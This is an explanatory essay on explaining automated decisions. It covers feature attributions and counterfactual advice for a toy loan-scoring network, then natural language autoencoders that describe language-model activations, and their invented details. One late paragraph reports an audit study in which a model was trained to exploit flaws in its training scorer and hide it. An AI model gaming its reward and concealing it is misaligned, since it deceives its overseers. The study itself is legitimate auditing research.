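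Sudjianto and Burakov describe an applicant who had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 percent of their available credit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, whose average credit use was also 53 percent, the late payment explained the entire gap. Everyone in the similar group had also been late with a payment, but they used only 27 percent of their credit on average, so heavy credit use became the leading reason. The researchers picked this case because the change in the explanation was unusually large.

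Similar people are a good baseline for an applicant who asks, "Why me and not someone like me?" But they share the applicant's worst features, so the explanation leaves those features out. A lender could even pick a baseline to bring out whichever reason it found most convenient, so it makes sense to fix the baseline before anyone applies and name it in the letter.

### Inputs that go together

Facts about a person tend to be linked, so swapping them one at a time can describe someone who doesn't exist. For example, credit records often list a person's credit limit, balance, and the percentage of the limit in use. Changing one of these without the others makes the record impossible, and the network's score for it means little. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore swap all three as a block. This makes the reason vaguer, because the block's share doesn't show whether the balance was too high or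 the limit too low.

Filling in missing values from people who resemble the applicant, as in Lundberg and Lee's definition, also avoids most impossible combinations, but it can give a share of the blame to an input the network never uses. Suppose the bank also records postcodes, which the network ignores. If the average score is 6 overall but 5 in the applicant's postcode, revealing the postcode first lowers the expected score by a point, so the postcode gets part of the blame. If the missing values come from applicants in general, the postcode's share is zero. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the inputs are independent.

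For a letter of reasons, drawing from applicants in general is usually safer, because US rules require the reasons to be factors the lender actually scored. An investigator looking for hidden discrimination might prefer the other method, which shows that people from one postcode do worse even though the lender didn't score the postcode.

### How many reasons to give

A short list of reasons is easier to take in. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, advises in its official commentary that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. LIME limits the number of terms in an explanation, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest the limit could be as high as the user can handle.

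The decision may have depended on more than four inputs. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines a credit-risk model in which the top five inputs carried 67 percent of the total attribution, so listing only four reasons would have left out at least a third of it. It took eight inputs to reach 80 percent.

Longer lists have their own weakness, because the lower places are less reliable. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models of credit-card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest predictors kept roughly the same rank, but the ranks of the others varied a lot. The paper cautions against giving an unstable input as a reason even when it ranks near the top. Inputs can also tie. Against the typical applicant, savings and missed payments both have −2.5, so a bank that named only one would be choosing arbitrarily.

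### How often the methods disagree

Explainers can give different results even when they use the same baseline. Integrated Gradients, another common method, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant and adds up the effects of each small step. With the typical applicant as the baseline, it gives −1 for income, −2.4 for savings and −2.6 for missed payments. These also add up to −6, but missed payments alone now rank first.

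In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, and 21 had seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. The interviewees counted it as a disagreement if the most important inputs differed, came in a different order, or pointed in opposite directions. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They didn't mind if the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.

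Krishna and colleagues ran LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on several models and four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit records, which have twenty inputs, and stronger still on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. Some of the gradient methods consistently agreed with each other, which is unsurprising because they calculate similar things.

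To see how people settle these conflicts, they showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the reoffending network and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory or was newer (33 percent), that its explanation matched their intuition (32 percent), and that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables (23 percent). Fourteen participants had met the problem in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving it, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. Going by intuition is especially risky. An explanation that revealed the toy network's penalty on large savings would look wrong to most bankers, who might reject it even though it had found the fault.

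Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important inputs for a credit model overall, but LIME ranked owning a home outright first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* tested the effect of sorting numerical inputs into bins. With three wide bins, about 5 percent of SHAP's total attribution typically shifted, which was enough to reorder the middle of the list, but the top did not change. With five or more bins, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on the same case.

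Models that make the same decision can also have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons, across 20 datasets, between models that gave the same prediction for the same case. In 77 percent of the comparisons, at least one of the three inputs that SHAP ranked highest differed. This difference need not be an error in SHAP, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. An applicant refused by two banks may therefore get different but accurate reasons from each.

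*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree about them more often. That would spare engineers some confusion, but two explainers can agree and both be wrong. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each is correct under its own assumptions. Their view fits the toy example, where every conflict comes from a different comparison or a different way of dividing the points. It doesn't apply to LIME's random variation, which is noise that more samples would reduce.

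### Heat maps

An attribution for a photograph or a medical scan is usually a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that counted most. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out different combinations of patches and records how the prediction changes. Gradient methods give each pixel its own score.

In a loan application each input already has a meaning, so a reader can learn something from "savings, −2.5", but a pixel in a scan has no such label. If a heat map highlights the lower part of a lung, the network may have responded to the texture of the tissue, the edge of the heart or the brightness of the scan, and the colours look the same in each case. A doctor will tend to see whatever they would have looked for there, and a patient without medical training can't even guess. Günther and colleagues quote a medical critique in which Ghassemi and others write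 that such methods rely "on humans to decide what a given explanation might mean".

Some reasons for a decision aren't found in any particular part of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole photograph, so no choice of patches can explain the label. How well the methods agree on images also depends on the size of the pieces they rank. Krishna and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001, which is no better than chance.

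Heat maps over text are easier to read because the highlighted pieces are words, but someone still has to decide how to divide the text. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users group the words themselves. In its example, a language model advised a customer who dislikes raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Highlighting whole sentences showed roughly where the reason was, and splitting them into phrases picked out "signature and only dish". Four experts preferred explanations based on human groupings in 64 percent of comparisons with two automatic methods. The four novices who tried the tool found it helpful for understanding the model but rated its ease of use at only 3 out of 7, so a bank could hardly expect applicants to work out their own explanations with it.

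## Saying what would have led to a different decision

An attribution shows an applicant which facts counted against them, but not how far any of those facts would have to change. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision. For the refused loan, one such explanation is "With 3,000 euros more in savings, you would have got the loan." The Court of Justice suggested that a court could accept this kind of answer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people such statements after every automated decision, favourable or not.

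Most applicants who are told what would have led to a different decision will read it as advice. They want recourse, meaning steps they can take to get a different decision later. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contesting, which means trying to overturn the decision already made.

### Searching for the nearest approval

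During training, a computer keeps the data about past borrowers fixed and adjusts the weights. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They keep the weights fixed and adjust the applicant's data until the score reaches a target, while changing the data as little as possible. The search looks for the altered case x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where:

- x is the applicant's real case, f(x′) is the network's score for the altered case, and y′ is the target score, here 4.
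- (f(x′) − y′)² grows as the score misses the target.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two cases.
- λ sets how much a miss matters compared with the distance. The computer raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to the target.

The search moves in small steps, so it can miss a good answer. Like the gradient methods, a search that starts from this applicant's real case cannot detect that savings could help. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random cases and keep the best result, but even that may not be the nearest case with a different decision. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls that nearest case a strong counterfactual and any case with a different decision a weak one. The search methods used in practice guarantee only a weak counterfactual.

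To find the nearest case, someone has to decide how to compare euros with missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, which is the median distance between an applicant's value and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people differ a lot in that input. Suppose the MAD at this bank is 10,000 euros for income, 2,000 euros for savings and 1 for missed payments. Each of these changes would have brought the score to exactly 4:

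| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| No missed payment instead of one | 1 / 1 = 1 |
| Savings of 4,000 euros instead of 1,000 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 |
| Income of 50,000 euros instead of 30,000 | 2 / 1 = 2 |

Adding up absolute changes tends to produce answers that alter only a few inputs. If the bank squared each scaled change before adding them, and left the missed payment unchanged, the nearest approval would need 6,000 euros more income and 2,400 euros more savings, which is harder to remember and act on.

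A poor distance measure can also produce nonsensical answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared differences, one answer required an earlier grade average of −1.6. With the MAD formula, the exam score changed instead and the earlier grades stayed the same.

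### Keeping the advice possible

For the black students in that experiment, the nearest case with an average prediction also changed their race to white. This is useless as advice, but it is good evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. Tools for recourse usually rule out such changes. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026), for example, requires the search to keep any demographic trait that a person can't change fixed. In the loan example, the bank would fix missed payments at 1, since the applicant can't undo the one they missed, and the nearest change would then be to savings.

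But the same restriction can hide the real reason for a refusal. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that people may believe factors under their control settled their case when the decision largely depended on something they couldn't change. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended. A bank could deal with this by giving the missed payment as a reason and the savings as advice.

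The altered case should also be realistic. For a network that predicted diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues kept every input within the range found in the training data. A stricter test is whether the altered case resembles any real person in that data. Useful counterfactuals are much harder to find for images, because the same kind of search often finds a change that people can barely see but that flips the network's label. Such a change is a correct counterfactual, but a patient would learn nothing about their scan from it.

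### Why applicants and firms like them

A counterfactual is short, and a reader can understand it without knowing how a network works. Wachter and colleagues contrast the millions of adjustable numbers in a large network with the roughly seven items people can hold in working memory. Huang and Grote cite psychological research suggesting that children learn to reason about how the past could have gone differently sometime between ages five and twelve.

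Firms like counterfactuals because they can generate them automatically, without simplifying the model or publishing it. Each one reveals only a case in which the decision would have changed. But a firm reveals more of its model as it gives more of them, and Barocas and colleagues argue that enough examples could eventually reveal all of it. In the toy network, a competitor could work out that the bank penalises large savings from just two answers, that 4,000 euros of savings would be enough and that 9,000 would be too much.

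### Choosing which change to report

*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* lists five common criteria for judging a counterfactual:

- validity: whether it really leads to the desired decision
- proximity: how small the change is
- sparsity: how few inputs it alters
- minimality: how close the new score is to the threshold
- plausibility: how closely the altered case resembles real people

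Savings of 4,000 euros and an income of 50,000 each change one input and give a score of exactly 4. If both also seem plausible, the choice between them depends on proximity, which is measured relative to the bank's other applicants. At a bank with a MAD of 20,000 euros for income and 1,000 for savings, the distance would be 1 for income and 3 for savings. The same applicant would then be told about income instead, even if the network were identical.

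Barocas and colleagues think it makes more sense to measure distance by how much money, effort or time the change would take. In their example, an applicant could qualify for a loan with 5,000 dollars more income or six more months in their job. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait. Someone who needs the loan now and can move to a better-paid job would rather hear about income. A bank could tailor its advice by collecting information about people's health, families and plans, but that would invade their privacy.

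A simpler solution is to report several changes and let the applicant choose, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. For the refused loan, the bank could mention both savings and income, which would take one more sentence.

Choosing which change to report also gives the lender some power. A bank sets the interest rate as well as deciding whether to lend, and Barocas and colleagues note that it could report the change that leads to its most profitable loan. An applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may not realise that a different change would have qualified them for a cheaper one.

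### What the reader assumes

Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old loan applicant with an income of 50,000 dollars and 4,000 dollars in her account. The bank refuses her and suggests raising the balance to 14,000 dollars. She plans to increase her income by 5,000 dollars a year and save the difference, so that she can apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that neither the higher income nor her age will cause the bank to refuse her again. Günther and colleagues identify three assumptions that people make when they read such advice. In the formal versions of these assumptions, f is the score, t is the threshold, x₀ is the applicant's case and x_C is the altered case.

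1. **More of the same also works.** Take a set of approved cases that includes x_C. For every case x in the set and every λ ≥ 0, f(x + λeⱼ) ≥ t, where eⱼ is one unit of input j. In words, raising that input further never loses anyone the loan.
2. **The advice survives other changes.** There are limits l and u, with l < x_C < u, such that f(x) ≥ t for every case x between them. In words, the bank approves everyone in a box around the altered case.
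3. **Similar people get similar advice.** There are limits l and u, with l < x₀ < u, such that f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)) for every case x between them. In words, the bank refuses everyone in a box around the applicant but would approve them all after the same change.

The limits apply to each input separately. The advice to have 4,000 euros in savings runs into trouble with the first two assumptions:

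| Income (euros) | Savings (euros) | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4,000 | 1 | 4 | Approved |
| 30,000 | 8,000 | 1 | 4 | Approved |
| 30,000 | 9,000 | 1 | 3 | Refused |
| 30,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 1 | Refused |

An applicant who saves more than 8,000 euros to be safe gets another refusal. One who reaches 4,000 euros but misses a second payment has a lower score than at the start. After a second missed payment, savings alone can't get them the loan, because their score peaks at 3 when they have 6,000 euros saved.

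Strictly speaking, this advice fails the second condition even without another missed payment. Since 4,000 euros is the exact minimum, saving one euro less means a refusal, so no box fits around the altered case. It also fails the third condition, because somebody with 999 euros who saved another 3,000 would still be one euro short. Searching for the smallest change tends to produce borderline cases like this one.

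The bank could solve the problem by asking for slightly more savings. With 5,000 euros saved, the applicant's score would be 5, which leaves room for their details to vary without changing the decision. The bank could truthfully write that the applicant would get the loan with savings between 4,500 and 7,500 euros, as long as their income stayed above 25,000 euros and they missed no more payments. Günther and colleagues propose giving such limits alongside the advice, on what they call an explanation card.

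They also prove that a counterfactual is informative if it meets the second or third condition, and uninformative if it meets neither. An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions about other cases that the reader couldn't rule out from the original decision alone. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves a related result about classes of models. Counterfactuals are uninformative if the score can be any smooth function of the inputs, but informative if there is a limit on how fast the score can change. An applicant doesn't know which kind of model the bank uses, so the bank has to tell them the limits.

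### Changing an input and acting in the world

A counterfactual changes some inputs and holds the others constant, which people often can't do. Wachter and colleagues defended this simplification, arguing that working out how all the inputs affect one another is very difficult and isn't needed when someone only wants to check their data for errors. These effects matter much more when someone wants advice. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) contrasts a statement such as "If your annual income were $10,000 higher, your loan would have been approved" with a recommended action, such as extending a mortgage from 10 to 20 years. The applicant can simply agree to the longer mortgage, but has to work out how to raise their income.

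How a person makes the suggested change can affect the result. Barocas and colleagues consider a lender that looks at income and length of employment. Someone who moves to a better-paid job raises their income but resets their length of employment, and may still be refused. Someone who waits for a raise in their current job improves both, and may need a smaller raise than the lender suggested. If the lender mentions only income, the applicant has no way of knowing that changing jobs is risky.

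Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, work out a simple case. A lender approves a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so the gap is 0.5, and the obvious advice is to earn 0.5 more. But suppose people spend a share α of any extra income. Earning δ more then widens the gap by only δ(1 − α), and the applicant needs

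δ = 0.5 / (1 − α)

If α is 0.5, they need to earn 1 more, twice what the obvious advice suggested. If α is 1 or higher, no increase in income is enough.

The refused applicant could have a similar problem if they follow the advice to save 3,000 euros. If they save part of it by putting off a bill, they may miss a second payment, which would lower their score to 1. Circumstances can also change on their own between two applications. Plečko and colleagues compare this to a student retaking an exam, who may follow the advice to attend office hours and still do worse if they are sleeping badly or under more stress.

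### When the bank retrains the network

Saving 3,000 euros takes time, and the bank may retrain its network before the applicant returns. Suppose retraining changes just one weight, so that h2 becomes max(0, S − 2.5M). With 4,000 euros saved, the applicant now scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and the bank refuses them again. With 5,000 euros they would have scored 4.5 and got the loan.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, were the first to measure how often advice stops working after a model is retrained. They trained models on one set of records, generated advice, retrained the models on later records, corrected records or records from another country, and checked whether the advice still worked. The share that failed ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the data, the model and the method. On bail records from 1978 and 1980, retraining invalidated 91 percent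 of the advice from Wachter and colleagues' method for a small neural network, but only 0.1 percent for a larger one. Both networks were about 99 percent accurate, so high accuracy gives little assurance that advice will keep working. Rawal and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that advice is more likely to fail when it involves smaller changes.

In a newer benchmark, *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) compared methods under the same conditions. They trained neural networks on four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each, for example by retraining on resampled data, starting from different random weights or adding new records. The advice from Wachter and colleagues' method worked for between 52 percent of the altered networks, on a set of credit records called HELOC, and 68 percent, on breast cancer data. Yet each kind of alteration changed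 fewer than 5 percent of the networks' ordinary predictions on average. The advice was probably so much more fragile than the predictions because it puts people very close to the threshold.

More reliable advice usually asks for more. These are the results for the credit records, with the size of the change measured as the average change per input after scaling:

| Method | Advice that still worked | Size of the change |
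|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbour, which uses the closest favourable case | 83% | 0.86 |
| RobX, which looks for cases where small changes leave the decision the same | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX with a stricter setting | 100% | 1.37 |

The ordinary version of RobX made its advice almost completely reliable, but the changes it recommended were a little over twice as large. Some applicants might accept a higher savings target in return for near certainty, but it would not help those who could never reach it. Kostrzewa and Zięba didn't test whether people could make the changes.

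A mathematical guarantee may cover only the mildest kind of retraining. One method in the benchmark, APΔS, guarantees with high probability that its advice will remain valid after small random changes to the weights. On the breast cancer data, 94 percent of its advice remained valid after such changes, but only 11 percent did after retraining from different starting weights.

Advice can stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers and has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or share a lot of code on the website GitHub. Studying for the degree improves a person's skills, but posting code is mostly a sign of skill, and free tools can fake it. If the company advises rejected candidates to post more code, many will do so, posting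 code will stop predicting skill, and the retrained model will give it no weight. Similarly, if refused loan applicants borrowed 3,000 euros from relatives for a week to raise their savings, savings would become a worse guide to who repays.

König and colleagues tested this with simulated data and with a model of first-year college grades based on real records. In the college model, among people who had followed standard counterfactual advice, retraining cut the acceptance rate by nearly 80 percent. In every test, people who had followed advice to change only the causes of good performance were accepted at the same rate after retraining. The researchers had made the signs of good performance easier to change than the causes, so 80 percent is closer to a bad case than a typical one. They recommend giving only advice that would make the person better qualified, which for a loan means better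 able to repay. To do that, a bank would need to know what makes people repay, and it can't learn this from a network trained to predict repayment.

Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a person who makes the suggested change gets the loan even if the model has since changed. The bank, rather than the applicant, would then bear the risk of retraining. It would presumably want the promise to expire, since it might have to lend to people whom its newer network rates as unlikely to repay. It would also have to state what else must stay the same, or it might have to lend to someone who had saved 4,000 euros but missed three more payments.

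## Turning the network's internal states into words

Attributions and counterfactuals come from changing a network's inputs and recording how its score changes. They leave out the activations in between, where the network combines facts about the applicant. Researchers have long tried to describe these activations directly, and some methods can now describe a language model's activations in ordinary English, although many of the details are wrong.

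### Naming units and features

The simplest way to describe a unit is to find the inputs that activate it most and write down what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts how researchers automated this in 2023 for GPT-2, an early language model, and judged each description by how well it predicted when the unit would be active.

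A label can do well on that test and still fail to describe what the unit does. In the toy network, the people with the highest values of h2 all have large savings, and the label "large savings" works for everyone who has never missed a payment. But someone with 6,000 euros saved and three missed payments has an h2 of zero.

Single units in large networks often respond to several concepts, so researchers turned to patterns across many units, which they call features. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of these patterns and rebuilds each set of activations from just a few of them. Nothing in its training makes the patterns readable, so someone still has to label them and check the labels. In one check, researchers asked Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered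 "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the label, but Šekrst and Geld point out that tracing the features behind a single prompt takes a lot of human work.

Engineers can get more exact explanations from an image network if they design it to provide them. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) designed a network whose score for each label is exactly the sum of contributions from its features. In their example, a feature for the colour yellow supplies 4.3 percent of the score for "school bus". A bank or hospital can't add this property to a network it already uses, and people still have to work out what each feature stands for.

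Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the outputs of its earlier tools as "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret". It presents natural language autoencoders as a way to skip that interpretation.

### A round trip through text

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that works on language models. Its input is a list of activations from one layer of the model at one point in a text, and its code is a few short paragraphs of English.

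One model, the verbalizer, receives the activations and writes the English. A second model, the reconstructor, gets only the English and tries to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts both to reduce the loss

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where:

- h is the original list of activations.
- z is the text that the verbalizer writes for h.
- R(z) is the list that the reconstructor rebuilds from z.
- ‖h − R(z)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and E takes the average over many activations and texts.

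To measure progress, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations. An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVE of 0 means it is no better than guessing h̄ every time.

The toy network shows what a middling score can leave out. Suppose texts about the four people from the loan example convey h1 perfectly but contain nothing about h2, so the reconstructor always guesses the average h2, which is 0.75. (h3 is zero for all four.)

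| Person | Real h1 and h2 | Rebuilt h1 and h2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Ana | 3 and 1 | 3 and 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| Ben | 2 and 2 | 2 and 0.75 | 1.5625 |
| Carla | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0.75 | 0.5625 |

The average error is 0.6875. Guessing the average for both units would give an error of 1.375, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.6875/1.375 = 0.5. The refused applicant and Ben could still get the same text, even though the bank lent to Ben.

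Both the verbalizer and the reconstructor start as copies of the language model under study. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because the model has never received activations in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both copies on these summaries, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the main stage of training, the verbalizer writes texts for new activations and becomes more likely to write texts that let the reconstructor rebuild those activations accurately. The reconstructor improves at the same time. For three versions of Claude, the final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

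### Why the texts need not be readable or true

The loss depends only on two lists of numbers, so the wording matters only if it affects how well the second list matches the first. If the verbalizer wrote "turnip" whenever the toy network's activations were 2, 0 and 0, and the reconstructor learned to turn "turnip" back into those numbers, the loss would be zero. Similarly, in early experiments without the summaries, some texts became garbled even as the FVE rose. Training first on Claude's summaries gives the verbalizer a readable style, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from that style. The resulting texts don't seem to rely on a hidden code, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

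Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from a text. Suppose a verbalizer always swapped "approved" and "refused", and the reconstructor swapped them back. Every score would stay the same, but anyone who took the texts at face value would be misled.

The text can also contain mistakes without any such code. Šekrst and Geld imagine a text saying that the activations respond to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activations, so the second part, the actual explanation, could be false while barely lowering the score. Researchers therefore need other evidence before they believe the explanation.

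### A planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and applied the verbalizer at the end of the line. The verbalizer's output repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the next line with "rabbit". This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance.

To test this, the researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, scaled up the difference between the results, and added it to the model's real activations. About half the time, the poem changed as intended, with endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Other attempts produced odd phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

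Adding a "mouse" pattern to a model might make it write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme, an objection that a further experiment partly answers. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They then edited the verbalizer's text so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. When they added the resulting difference to the activations, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention any particular answer. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activations influenced the choice, but think it is still unclear whether the activations held a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or just a leaning towards certain answers.

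### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to an all-English message in Russian or another language. In one case, the verbalizer's texts described the user as a Russian speaker even before the message mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They found the same pattern in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

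Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated some of the users' messages in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. Such examples would have taught the model to guess a user's native language from faint clues and answer in it. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

"Why did it reply in Russian?" therefore has two answers. The first is that the network's activations represented the user as a Russian speaker. The second is that the half-translated examples in its training led to that state. The verbalizer supplied only the first answer, since activations don't record which examples shaped the weights. The second came from a hunch and a search. A stronger test of the second answer would be to retrain the model without the faulty examples and see whether the Russian replies stopped.

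If the refused loan applicant had 9,000 euros in savings, the network's internal state would explain the refusal, because h3 would be 3, which takes 6 points off the score. But whether that penalty makes sense depends on the records of past borrowers, so a person who thinks the rule is unfair needs the explanation about training.

Getting that answer usually requires access to the training data, which a supplier may refuse to provide. Anthropic tested whether an autoencoder could help without that data. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the program that scores its answers during training, and to hide this. They set an AI agent to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Anthropic reports that agents with an autoencoder succeeded only 12 to 15 percent of the time, but agents with other tools succeeded less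 than 3 percent of the time.

### Invented details

The texts about the carrot poem also quoted a line, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in the prompt. Such inventions are common. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for other companies' language models. They used a language model to split each text into claims and compare those with the passage that produced the activations.

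| Language model under study | Claims that the passage contradicted or didn't support | Share of the text these claims took up |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |

Many of these unsupported claims were plainly false, though an unsupported claim can be true. For example, one passage gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a text about that passage from Lek and colleagues' study gave three different names, all wrong.

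The texts still contained enough information for a language model that saw nothing else to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. They tend to get the general subject right and the details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same with Claude. One text correctly identified a passage's subject as Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

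*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) helps explain why. Dingeto replaced single claims in texts about Qwen2.5-7B with false alternatives and checked whether the rebuilt activations got worse. They got worse for only about 2 percent of the specific claims. The test probably misses some claims that matter, so the true figure may be higher, but the score clearly depends far more on the gist than on specific facts. Denamganaï cites an even more worrying experiment, in which researchers started an autoencoder on deliberately implausible descriptions. It rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one, even though its descriptions contained only about a tenth as many plausible claims.

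It is unclear whether more training leads to more false or unsupported claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant for Claude. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three smaller models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest some rules of thumb for readers:

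- Look for themes and put little weight on single details.
- Give a claim more weight if it recurs in the texts for several neighbouring words.
- Check claims about the original passage against the passage.
- Confirm anything important with a different method.

These rules work best for claims about what the model read. Claims about how the model used that material can't be checked against any passage. Šekrst and Geld object that independent tests are hardest to find for hidden motives, which the tool is supposed to detect.

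Denamganaï measured how much a careful reader could learn from a text about a conversation. A language model read the text and had to pick out the true account of the conversation from close but false alternatives. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (a perfect ranking), it scored 12 with texts about Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 with texts about Gemma-3-12B. It scored between 92 and 100 when it read the conversation itself.

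### Later attempts to improve the texts

Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. Suppose the activations could point up, down, left or right. A text that rules out up and down is informative, but the average of left and right is the same as the average of all four, so the loss doesn't reward the text for ruling them out. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a text for narrowing down the possible activations even when the average doesn't move. On three models, it kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of false claims.

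In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) fed activations from many layers and from earlier points in the passage to the verbalizer. In a short final stage of training, they also rewarded claims that a language model judged true. Accuracy improved substantially, but when they used the same reward throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges.

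However, the texts didn't keep getting better at revealing what had caused an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then put the square beside a wrong option in the last question. If the model answered wrongly, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. They then asked a language model to judge, from the verbalizer's text alone, whether the square had been responsible. The judging model's accuracy rose early in training, but further training and the new design brought no clear gain.

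Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's results suggest that this information can be present but lost when the activations are put into words. In a similar experiment on two other models, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum fitted to read one fact from the activations, could detect whether a hint had caused the answer, but the verbalizer's texts never mentioned the hint.

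Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether common tools for studying language models help an AI agent predict how editing a model's prompt will change its behaviour. None of the tools helped, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to know what would have changed a decision. Bazzani and Mossing report that the tools included autoencoders.

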